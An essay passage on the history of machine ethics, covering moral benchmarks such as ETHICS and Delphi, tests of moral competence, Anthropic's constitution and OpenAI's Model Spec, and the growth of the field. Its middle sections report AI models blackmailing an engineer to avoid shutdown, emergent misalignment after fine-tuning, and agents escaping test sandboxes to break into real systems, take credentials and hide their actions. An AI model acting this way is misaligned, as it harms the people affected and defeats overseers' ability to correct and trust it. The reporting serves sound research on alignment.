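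The two results are compatible because the Ledger's failed predictions include sweeping claims about AI's effect on jobs, while Todd mostly scored forecasts of test results and revenue. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. People seem to have recently underestimated how fast AI would get better at well-defined tasks, while some of its best-known promoters overestimated how fast it would change work.

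Todd's scoring is limited evidence about timelines. He chose which forecasts to include and judged some of them himself, and a finding that people expected too little progress favors the view he had already argued in a 2025 article, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The misses he counted are also more like one large mistake than many separate ones, since anyone who underestimated the trend after 2024 would have been too low on several tests at once. And a group that expected too little progress over 18 months may overcorrect, especially when a single report can move its forecasts by a year.

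## What changed when AI systems could discuss ethics and act on their own?

The Andersons had to give MedEthEx its moral concepts by hand. They picked the three duties, and a person scored every action before the program could compare them. A language model learns to predict text, and people write so much about promises, cruelty and fairness that it picks up moral language. Nobody has to program the idea that breaking a promise is usually wrong. Researchers could therefore study whether a machine's moral judgments were sound. Once companies let models use computers without constant supervision, researchers could also study whether the models acted on those judgments.

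### What a language model knows about ethics

In 2020 some researchers thought machine ethics would matter one day but was outside the scope of machine learning for now. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, set out to show that work could start at once. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts:

- Justice: whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, or whether someone deserves something.
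- Duties: whether an excuse is good enough. If someone asks you to walk their dog, "it was walked 30 minutes ago" is a fair answer, but "the neighbours don't walk theirs" isn't.
- Virtue: which character trait a person shows, for instance by returning extra change to a shop assistant.
- Well-being: which of two events is more pleasant.
- Common sense: whether someone has clearly done something wrong.

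The researchers avoided dilemmas. Paid workers wrote most of the examples, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers threw out any examples that caused disagreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

They also made a harder test by filtering out examples that a model could answer from superficial cues. The table gives average scores for some of the systems:

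| System | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Averaging the meanings of the words | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| BERT-base, trained on the dataset | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on the dataset | 71.0% | 47.9% |

The scores are better than they look. In the justice part, a model gets credit only if it answers every example in a related group correctly. Groups usually have four examples, so guessing succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). ALBERT-xxlarge scored 59.9% on the ordinary justice test. If its errors were independent, it got about 88% of single examples right, since 0.88⁴ is about 0.60.

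Some of the errors were absurd, though. For well-being, a model gives each event a number, U, and training treats the difference between two numbers as a probability:

Probability that A is more pleasant than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

One model gave winning $100,000 a value of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a value of 11.5. By this formula, the difference of 3.7 means the model assigned a probability of about 98% to the smaller prize being more pleasant. It also gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher value than a severe car accident. The models were also poor at recognising moral disagreement. Given one contentious story and one clear one, the best model identified the contentious one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

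Errors like these matter because Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that a model of human values might eventually restrain more powerful systems. Muehlhauser and Helm had warned of this danger, that a plausible measure of value can go badly wrong when a powerful machine maximises it. One of the examples in ETHICS refers to Bostrom's paperclip machine, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the dataset. So by 2020 the concerns of people who expected superintelligence had reached ordinary machine learning research, through a test about everyday situations.

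Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on anything a user typed. They trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgments by ordinary people about everyday situations. Delphi was sensitive to small changes of wording. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

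On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi agreed with the people who had supplied the moral judgments 92.8% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 60.2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi had learned from the same collection of judgments, while GPT-3 had no comparable training on it. The comparison therefore shows that a model can learn a particular group's verdicts, not that it has learned morality. Early users got Delphi to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. Its makers admitted that it was biased and inconsistent, and said it predicted what people would say, without claiming that people are right.

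The team included the philosopher Regina Rini and Oren Etzioni, who had worried in 1994 about software agents deleting irreplaceable files. Their reason for the work was similar to Allen's and the Andersons'. They argued that AI systems were already screening job applicants and driving cars, and that people couldn't supervise them closely enough. They didn't base their argument on a predicted date for human-level AI.

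### The right verdict for the right reason

As models got better at giving acceptable answers, researchers began to doubt that acceptable answers meant much. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) sets out a distinction Haas and colleagues made earlier that year between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. A test that scores only answers can't distinguish competence from imitation, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Examiners face the same difficulty with a student who has memorised the answers to old examination papers, and they usually solve it by setting a question the student hasn't seen.

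*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other obstacles to testing a model's moral judgment, both raised by Haas and colleagues. Moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, including some that aren't moral, so a tester can't easily vary one at a time. A model can also answer from incompatible moral outlooks depending on how someone asks, giving a utilitarian answer to one phrasing and a Kantian answer to another, so it is unclear which to assess.

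Some people would object to assessing moral competence in AI at all, because they reserve the term for beings that have motives and can care about others. By that definition, current models have no moral competence. The founders of machine ethics set aside whether machines could have these qualities and asked only whether a machine could act as if it were a moral agent. The facsimile problem makes that approach less satisfactory than it was, because a language model may be very good at seeming to be a moral agent.

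Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, thought that existing tests made things too easy. The scenarios came with their moral features already highlighted, the scoring concentrated on verdicts, and few tests checked whether a model noticed that it needed more information. They proposed scoring five abilities:

1. identifying the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. weighing how important each one is;
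3. giving moral reasons that connect the features to a judgment;
4. combining these into a coherent judgment;
5. recognising what information is missing.

Suppose a care home manager asks a model to rearrange the week's shifts and mentions in passing that one resident has stopped eating. In an ordinary test, the model would be asked whether it is wrong to neglect a resident who won't eat, and almost any model would answer yes. A test of the first ability would check whether the model mentions the resident at all, and a test of the last would check whether it asks if a doctor knows. These tests seem much closer to what people need from a machine. They would also have been fair tests of MedEthEx, which could only consider the features that someone had entered.

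Kilov and colleagues compared models with ethicists. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes dropping the human standard and instead checking whether an agent meets structural conditions that must hold before anyone decides which values it should have. This avoids arguing about whose ethics to use, but a model could be perfectly coherent and still have terrible values, so this kind of test can only be a first step.

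Two studies from March 2026 looked at the reasons models give. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stage, a child obeys to avoid punishment. Most adults appeal to other people's approval or to the law, and only a minority reach the last two stages, where they argue from social contracts and universal principles. All 13 models in the study overwhelmingly used the language of the last two stages, regardless of their size or the prompt. Some also gave a lofty justification and then chose an action that didn't fit it.

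Kohlberg's method works on people partly because a child can't easily imitate an argument that they don't understand. A language model has learned from the writings of philosophers, so doing well by this method doesn't show that it is morally more mature than most adults. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests a better test, with pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer is wrong. A model that follows its own reasons should do well on both dilemmas in a pair, while one that just produces fine language should fail one of them.

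*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of whether a model reaches a verdict before considering the case. A second model reads the first model's written reasoning about a quarrel between two people. It skips the summary of the story, divides the rest into thirds, and looks for a verdict in the first third. If the first model calls one person selfish there, before examining the other side, the rest of its analysis may merely defend that verdict. But an early verdict can be correct, and experienced judges often form one quickly. It is also uncertain how closely a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

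### Language models in the Moral Machine

Researchers could compare the models' answers with the 40 million human decisions from the Moral Machine, but at first they had trouble getting the models to answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in initial tests models frequently refused to choose who should die. Refusing is arguably reasonable, and many of the website's human visitors might have done the same if they had been given the option.

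When models do answer, their answers mostly match people's. In *AI Ghosts in the Moral Machine*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes a study in which four popular models generally favored saving more lives, humans over pets, the young over the old and women over men. The models sometimes disagreed with one another, and some of their preferences conflicted with those of human visitors, so they were not just repeating an average of human opinion.

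Larger models come closer to the human answers. According to *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), the improvement follows a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a fixed factor always shrinks its distance from human preferences by the same proportion. If the exponent were −0.1, for example, a model ten times as large would be about 21% closer, and one a hundred times as large would be about 37% closer.

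Whether this is progress depends on what people want from the model. Human visitors strongly preferred to spare the young, so a model that obeyed Germany's rule against distinguishing people by age would score worse on this measure than one that broke it. The result does show that ordinary training with more text and computing improves a model's knowledge of people's preferences, without anyone programming them in. It provides very little evidence of how the model would behave if it were driving.

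### Knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models a goal and access to a company's email in fictional scenarios. In one, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from such a case. The model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and then argued that its goal was more important. It had the moral concept it needed and applied it almost correctly, but this didn't stop it from using the affair as leverage.

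The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in "Emergent Misalignment" that training on a narrow task could damage a model's conduct in general. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without warning them. Afterwards, the model gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. Since the code was the same, the model had apparently learned from what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

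These results changed the problem for companies, because a list of forbidden actions doesn't help much if a model can break a rule it has just identified, and if training on one small task can alter its behaviour everywhere else. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that programmers would need to tell a machine what was right and also make it want to do it. In 2025, giving a machine that motivation became an ordinary engineering problem in products that millions of people used.

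### How a written statement of values enters a model

Part of Anthropic's response was *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its model Claude to have. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both main stages of training, according to *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). The constitution's two lead authors are philosophers, and several Claude models are also listed as authors. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) explains that an earlier version relied more on explicit principles, while the new one emphasises judgment in particular situations.

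A model can't follow a document just because its makers have published it. Kutasov and colleagues describe three ways in which the text gets into Claude:

1. Before the model learns to hold conversations, Anthropic trains it on documents that another model has written about the constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The model learns from them as it learns from any other text.
2. Anthropic then trains it on sample conversations with good answers. To write these, Claude invents a user with a difficult problem, drafts a reply, compares the draft with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites it.
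3. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward, including for refusing harmful requests.

Anthropic's procedure is a kind of hybrid of Wallach and Allen's top-down and bottom-up methods, because people write the principles and the model learns them from examples.

The most useful experiment compared different kinds of sample conversation. The researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average in three fictional tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They then trained copies of it on different material, which they measured in tokens, or fragments of words:

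| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of why | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model improved only slightly, even though every training example showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. Adding the reasons had a much larger effect. Training on advice to users worked just as well with about a twenty-eighth of the material, even though in those conversations the user had the dilemma and the AI only talked. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its reply to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the quality of the reasoning accounted for most of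 the improvement.

Documents and stories also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude had treated the fictional test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction usually does, with an AI that turns on people. In support of this, the model behaved worse in one of the tests when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude. Anthropic therefore had a model write thousands of stories in which AIs behave decently. Asimov had begun his robot stories for a similar reason.

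### How far does the training carry over?

The result for advice is good evidence that moral training can transfer, because advising a user is very different from deciding whether to blackmail an engineer. Some kinds of training transfer much less. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations designed to resemble the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5 would have seemed safe on the blackmail test alone. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it.

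The researchers also checked whether the model had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its content better also gave answers to open questions that were more consistent with it and blackmailed less, so some of the content seems to have affected their behaviour. However, a model's answers changed when the researchers asked what "you" think instead of what Claude thinks. That gap remained even in Opus 4.5 and suggests that the model had learned a good description of Claude without fully identifying with it.

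The study has the usual weaknesses of a company's research on its own product. Anthropic designed the tests, the training and most of the scoring, and ran the experiments mainly on its smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that a score of 0% on their tests doesn't rule out a situation in which Claude would do serious harm. They also don't know why training on documents teaches the constitution better than training on conversations. Without an explanation, nobody can be confident that the method will still work on much more capable models.

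### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. The Moral Machine also surveyed the public, but OpenAI used its survey to revise rules for a product already in use.

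In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to rising capability, explaining that as models become smarter and their actions more consequential, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. This is one of the clearest statements from any participant that progress in AI made the work necessary, though it refers to a trend already under way rather than to a date for human-level AI.

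The five values also bring together alignment and machine ethics, two fields that had different aims. Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, is alignment in the narrow sense. Minimising harm and acting with care also protect people other than the user, as machine ethics has traditionally tried to do. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers work within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow.

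Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects, the problem Weld and Etzioni had raised in 1994. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted that users can now override that guidance. He also thought many of the new examples had answers too obvious to teach a model much about hard cases.

More broadly, Mowshowitz criticises the Model Spec for still consisting of rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. He was sorry that OpenAI dropped its instruction to love humanity, which it had classed as a matter of style. *Teaching Claude Why* offers some experimental support for emphasising character, or at least for teaching reasons. But its experiments don't measure one advantage of rules, which is that an outsider can check whether a model broke a rule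 much more easily than whether it has a good character.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Models that entered real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the news led Anthropic to check its own tests. The company searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In one, the model took login details and a database.

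A fourth case turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. Dividing four cases by 481 million records would not give a meaningful failure rate, because in most of those records the model had no opportunity to enter a real system.

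In all four cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without some of their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Although the misbehaviour may seem to be a factual error rather than a moral one, Anthropic did not accept this as a full excuse, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, took a series of unauthorised actions.

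Any of these models could have explained why it is wrong to steal passwords, so the incidents suggest that better moral knowledge is not enough to prevent such behavior. One of the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says it has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it has released since Opus 4.5. Those methods had therefore probably shaped this model at least in part, which suggests that success on tests about blackmail did not fully carry over to hacking. But four known cases can't show how often such a model would do wrong, or how much worse it would have been without the training.

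These systems made robot morality a practical matter for people with no interest in moral philosophy. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* connects the new Model Spec to the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face break-in. A year earlier, Winfield had written that no ethical robots were in real use. By late 2026, companies were training widely used models on explicit moral reasons and checking millions of records to see whether the training had worked.

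### Philosophers on the payroll

Much of this work now takes place inside companies, and Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) describes several of the people doing it. Amanda Askell, who studied philosophy at Oxford and New York University, has worked on Claude's behaviour since 2021. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025 from the funder Open Philanthropy, where he had written about the danger that advanced AI might seek power. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality. DeepMind also hired Henry Shevlin from Cambridge to work on machine consciousness, human-AI relationships, and "AGI readiness".

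DeepMind and Anthropic each employ at least six philosophers, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Firmy AI zatrudniają filozofów. Chcą, by zadawali maszynom najtrudniejsze pytania*, which summarises a New York Times article. One of them, Geoff Keeling, wrote his doctoral thesis on the ethics of driverless cars and has since worked on the ethics of language models. At DeepMind, he ran workshops to help engineers think through the moral implications of their products.

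The same report gives the most direct evidence that expected progress in AI drew philosophers into the field. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said that society would need philosophy to guide it because AGI and superintelligence would change the human condition. This explains why an employer wants philosophers, but not necessarily why philosophers want the job. Robert Long, who left academic philosophy and founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems, compared his move to that of a frog in slowly heating water. Philosophers also took notice when ChatGPT and its successors began to behave in strikingly humanlike ways. Those who joined companies may have done so because of what AI could already do, what it might do next, or the six-figure salaries.

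The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some academics suspect the companies of "ethics-washing", or hiring philosophers to look responsible. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney who once taught Shevlin, disagrees and told Observer that the companies were hiring people who really probe the issues. The constitution supports him to some extent, because its lead authors had real influence over a training process. But even a sincere and able employee can find it hard to say that the company should stop selling something.

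### Theologians, economists and bioethicists

Work outside the companies has continued on a much smaller scale. In November 2026 the University of Manchester hosted the third International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR). Its programme chair was Louise Dennis, who had used model checking to verify an ethical robot in 2015. She recalled that only about five people had come to the first workshop, and described the present community as lively (Scallan, 2026, *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*).

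The theologian Malcolm Brown, who opened the workshop's tutorial, asked whether people want AI that is more like a human, or AI that treats them in a way that lets them be fully human. Machine ethics had mostly pursued the first, by trying to give machines some human moral judgment. Brown worried that people who define themselves by their intelligence will build machines that treat them as nothing more than their intelligence. His concern is close to Turkle's about the robot seal Paro, and it could remain even if a machine passed every test of moral competence.

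Marcus Pivato, an economist at the Sorbonne, spoke about what an agent should do when it doesn't know which moral theory is correct. One proposal treats the theories as voters. Suppose a care robot's patient refuses a dose, and the robot's designers give some credence to each of three theories. With invented numbers, a Borda count gives each theory's favourite option 2 points, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0, and then weights the points by credence:

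| Theory | Credence | Accept the refusal | Ask again later | Call the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise welfare | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect autonomy | 35% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Act as a caring person would | 25% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The robot asks again later. If it had simply followed the theory with the most credence, it would have called the doctor, which the other two theories rank last. The method finds a compromise without measuring welfare against autonomy, which the Andersons found very difficult. However, it doesn't account for how strongly a theory favours an option, and adding another option to the list can change the result. Economists are well placed to point out these problems because they have studied the defects of voting rules for decades.

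Radu Calinescu, an engineer at the University of York, presented a framework called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. It turns what people expect of a machine into precise rules that a computer can check. A rule might require a care robot to call for help within a minute of a fall, unless the patient is conscious and objects. This is the older style of machine ethics, in which a person writes each rule. Unlike a constitution, it allows an engineer to find out whether two rules conflict before the robot goes into use.

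Bioethicists have years of experience with the kind of case MedEthEx handled, and some doubt that either approach is enough. Larry Churchill's *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) began with the seemingly daily alarming reports about AI's power and the speed of its development, including reports of agents breaking into databases. He wrote that, unlike music and mathematics, "ethics has no prodigies," and argued that it takes emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning. A machine with excellent logic might still fail to notice that a situation raises a moral question. Kilov and colleagues put the ability to notice this first on their list.

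Churchill also noted that some AI agents had apparently realised they had crossed a line and then hidden what they had done. He took this to be the most elementary kind of morality, based on reward and punishment. If he is right, some models' statements about ethics fit the top of Kohlberg's scale, while their behaviour fits the bottom. His description doesn't fit every incident, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. He didn't rule out that more complex systems might develop an ethical sensibility, but he saw no reason to expect them to acquire only the best human qualities, since the wish for more power is just as human.

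## How much has the field grown, and did the forecasts cause it?

Research on robot morality has grown a great deal since 2005, but much of that growth came before AI researchers shortened their forecasts. Since 2022, forecasts have shortened and publications have multiplied, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both.

### What the counts include

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that writers often leave it unclear whether machine ethics covers all of AI ethics or only part of it. The number of publications in the field depends heavily on which definition we choose. *Responsible AI* (2024) reports that the AI community had published 17,799 articles on responsible AI since 2015. Responsible AI usually includes subjects such as privacy and fairness, which are more about what people do with AI than about what a machine should decide.

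At the other extreme, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, counted only papers that built an ethical machine or described one in enough detail to build. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" and "roboethics". Only 37 of the 706 results qualified. Following up references and the authors' other work brought the total to 49, which fall into these years:

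| Years | Papers | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2003 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2004–2009 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 2010–2013 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 2014–2015 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 2016–2017 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 2018 | 3 | 3.0 |

The numbers are small enough for chance to matter, and the low figure for 2018 may only mean that the search was done before databases had listed all that year's papers. Tolmeijer and colleagues also left out books, pure theory, and repeat papers by the same author on similar systems. They didn't search for "Friendly AI" because they considered it a theoretical approach. This probably excluded much of the work by people who expected superintelligence, so we can't tell from the list how much they contributed.

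Tyagi and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Roboethics*, searched more broadly. They found 1,405 documents from 2005 to 2021 in the Dimensions database and kept 567 after checking their relevance. The average number of documents per year rose from 7.4 in the first period, which they give as 2005 to 2010, to 50.6 in 2017 to 2021, with a peak of 68 in 2019. Some of the 567 have little to do with machine morality. The most cited is about service robots in business, and the third most cited describes the design of an artificial hand.

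These averages also show that most of the nearly sevenfold rise had happened by the middle period. The last five years, at 50.6 documents a year, account for 253 documents, and the first period accounts for about 40. That leaves around 270 for the years in between, or 40 to 46 a year, depending on which years the first period covers. The average for the last period was only 10% to 27% higher.

Searches for AI and ethics in general are harder to interpret. *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis of Publications on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2022) reports 147 papers from the 1990s, 453 from the 2000s and 720 from the 2010s. But the most cited of these papers appeared in *Annals of Surgery*, and the most frequent keywords include "robotics" and "curriculum", so the search evidently picked up many papers on medicine and engineering education.

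*AI Ethics* (2024) examines both how much the subject grew and how it changed. It divides the literature into an early phase (2004–2013), a phase about giving machines humanlike attributes (2014–2019), and a phase about AI that serves people (2020–2023). Machine ethics fits best in the middle phase. If this division is right, a rise in AI ethics papers after 2020 is weak evidence that machine ethics grew.

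Recent growth has been steepest in the broader subject of AI ethics. *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (2026) reports that publications more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 in both Web of Science and Scopus, two large research databases. *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) selected 39 studies of the ethics of language models from 2020 to June 2024, 26 of them from 2023.

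The best evidence that machine ethics itself grew after 2018 concerns reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched for papers that combined the two and appeared before January 2024. They got 605 results and kept either 62 or 48, since they give both figures. Only two of the 49 papers in the 2020 survey had relied on reinforcement learning. The comparison exaggerates the increase, because Vishwanath and colleagues also accepted theoretical papers and searched for "value alignment", but some of the increase must be real. Even so, they described machine ethics as "not a very large area of research".

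### Growth compared with all research

A field can grow quickly just because researchers are publishing more overall. Submissions to the preprint server arXiv have grown for many years, and AI now makes papers easier to write.

To correct for this, divide the field's growth by the growth of research as a whole. With invented numbers:

| | First year | Two years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on machine ethics | 200 | 600 | 3 times |
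| All papers | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 times |
| Machine ethics as a share of all papers | 0.02% | 0.03% | 1.5 times |

The number of machine ethics papers triples, but the field's share of all research rises by only half. If the number of AI papers grew fivefold over the same two years, the field's share of AI research would fall by 40%.

Digital ethics, which includes privacy and data protection, still shows strong growth after this correction. A search of Web of Science for terms such as "big data" and "informed consent", together with the contents of two specialist journals, gives 8,031 articles from 2000 to 2016. The yearly number rose about tenfold while research as a whole doubled, so digital ethics' share of all research rose about fivefold. The search covered only articles in English, so it missed books, which philosophers often write.

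Adjusting for the growth of research as a whole also changes the history of roboethics. If research doubles every 16 years, it grows by about 30% in six. Between Tyagi and Bhatnagar's first and middle periods, roboethics grew five- or sixfold, so its share of research more than quadrupled. From the middle period to 2017–2021, roboethics grew no faster than research as a whole.

Ethics started with a very small share of the papers at the main AI conferences. In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading venues in AI, robotics and computing for a broad list of ethical terms, including "privacy", "security" and "law" as well as "moral". The highest average for any of the AI and robotics conferences was about 12 matches per thousand titles. Two general AI conferences showed some growth,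 and the results for the other four were inconclusive. Terms such as "deep learning", by contrast, became much more common after 2010.

Titles are a crude measure, but Prates and colleagues checked them against abstracts where they could and found a similar pattern. AI researchers saw capabilities rise quickly in the 2010s but did not turn to ethics in large numbers. This is evidence against any simple version of the common explanation, at least for the people closest to the technology.

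### Who writes the papers

Much of the literature comes from people outside AI. The best breakdown by discipline covers a neighbouring subject, whether machines themselves deserve moral consideration. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, found 294 publications on it and recorded the lead author's discipline:

| Discipline | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
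| Philosophy or ethics | 82 | 28% |
| Law | 49 | 17% |
| Computer science or computer engineering | 30 | 10% |
| Communication or media | 28 | 10% |
| Psychology | 20 | 7% |
| Other social sciences | 18 | 6% |
| Robotics | 4 | 1% |
| All others | 63 | 21% |

Harris and Anthis excluded work that dealt only with whether machines could be moral agents, so these shares probably understate computer scientists' contribution to machine ethics. But Tyagi and Bhatnagar's results also suggest a large contribution from the humanities and law. Of the documents they analyzed, 46.5% had a single author, which is more typical of philosophy than of engineering. The two people with the most single-author papers were the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo.

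The mix of disciplines has also changed. Medical researchers and social scientists published most of the early work on digital ethics, but by 2016 computer scientists were publishing far more of it than anyone else. *A Worldwide Bibliometric Analysis* shows engineering and computer science leading from the 1980s, with sociology rising to second place in 2020 and 2021.

AI Impacts surveys people who publish in AI, so the dates it reports are weak evidence of what philosophers and lawyers expected. This matters for whether the forecasts caused the field's growth, because philosophers and lawyers wrote 45% of the publications that Harris and Anthis found.

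### Did the forecasts change first?

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved between 2016 and 2022. That change is too small to explain why the number of implemented systems per year doubled between 2014–2015 and 2016–2017, or why papers on reinforcement learning and ethics appeared after that. Most of the period between the surveys also came after the doubling, too late to have caused it.

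Roboethics grew most before the first of those surveys. Earlier surveys asked different people different questions, so there is no good series of forecasts for that period. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a date of 2040, which is earlier than the 2016 survey's date. The difference more likely comes from the choice of respondents than from forecasts moving later as the field grew.

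The median date may also be the wrong measure of expectation. A scholar could still think 2060 is the most likely date but begin to take a 10% chance of 2030 seriously. Public attention to superintelligence rose sharply after Bostrom's book in 2014 and the open letter in 2015. The increase in implemented systems in 2016 and 2017 fits that timing fairly well, if the systems took a year or two to build.

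But it comes too late to explain the start of the growth in roboethics. No year had more than 68 documents, so 2014, 2015 and 2016 together had at most 204. The middle period had 270 or so, which leaves at least 18 a year for its years before 2014, more than twice the early average. Unless many of the researchers publishing in those years had already come across Bostrom's argument, something else brought them to the field.

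The order of events is much less clear after 2022. Forecast timelines shortened sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the number of studies of language models also jumped in 2023. Many of those studies must have begun soon after ChatGPT's release. The researchers could have been responding to a new forecast, or simply to a chatbot that their students were using.

### What authors and funders gave as reasons

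Tolmeijer and colleagues sorted the reasons that authors in the field gave for their work. One was to prevent AI from harming society, and many who gave this reason argued that more autonomous and complex machines needed more elaborate ethics. Another was to understand ethical theory better by implementing it. Some authors also thought that robots might eventually behave more ethically than people. These reasons closely resemble the founders', and none depends on a forecast of human-level AI. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommended building ethical machines for particular kinds of work, partly because AGI didn't yet exist.

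Five years later, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, still began with machines' growing autonomy. They also worried about public trust, and mentioned news stories about a chess robot that broke a child's finger and a robot called Sophia that said it would destroy humans. They thought such stories, true or not, could hold back AI research. So the idea of dangerous, highly intelligent machines can encourage research even by people who don't expect such machines.

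A paper's introduction is weak evidence of why it was written, as Michael Anderson's recollection about the founding papers shows. But researchers had less reason to hide an interest in superintelligence in 2025, when Zhong and colleagues still emphasised autonomy.

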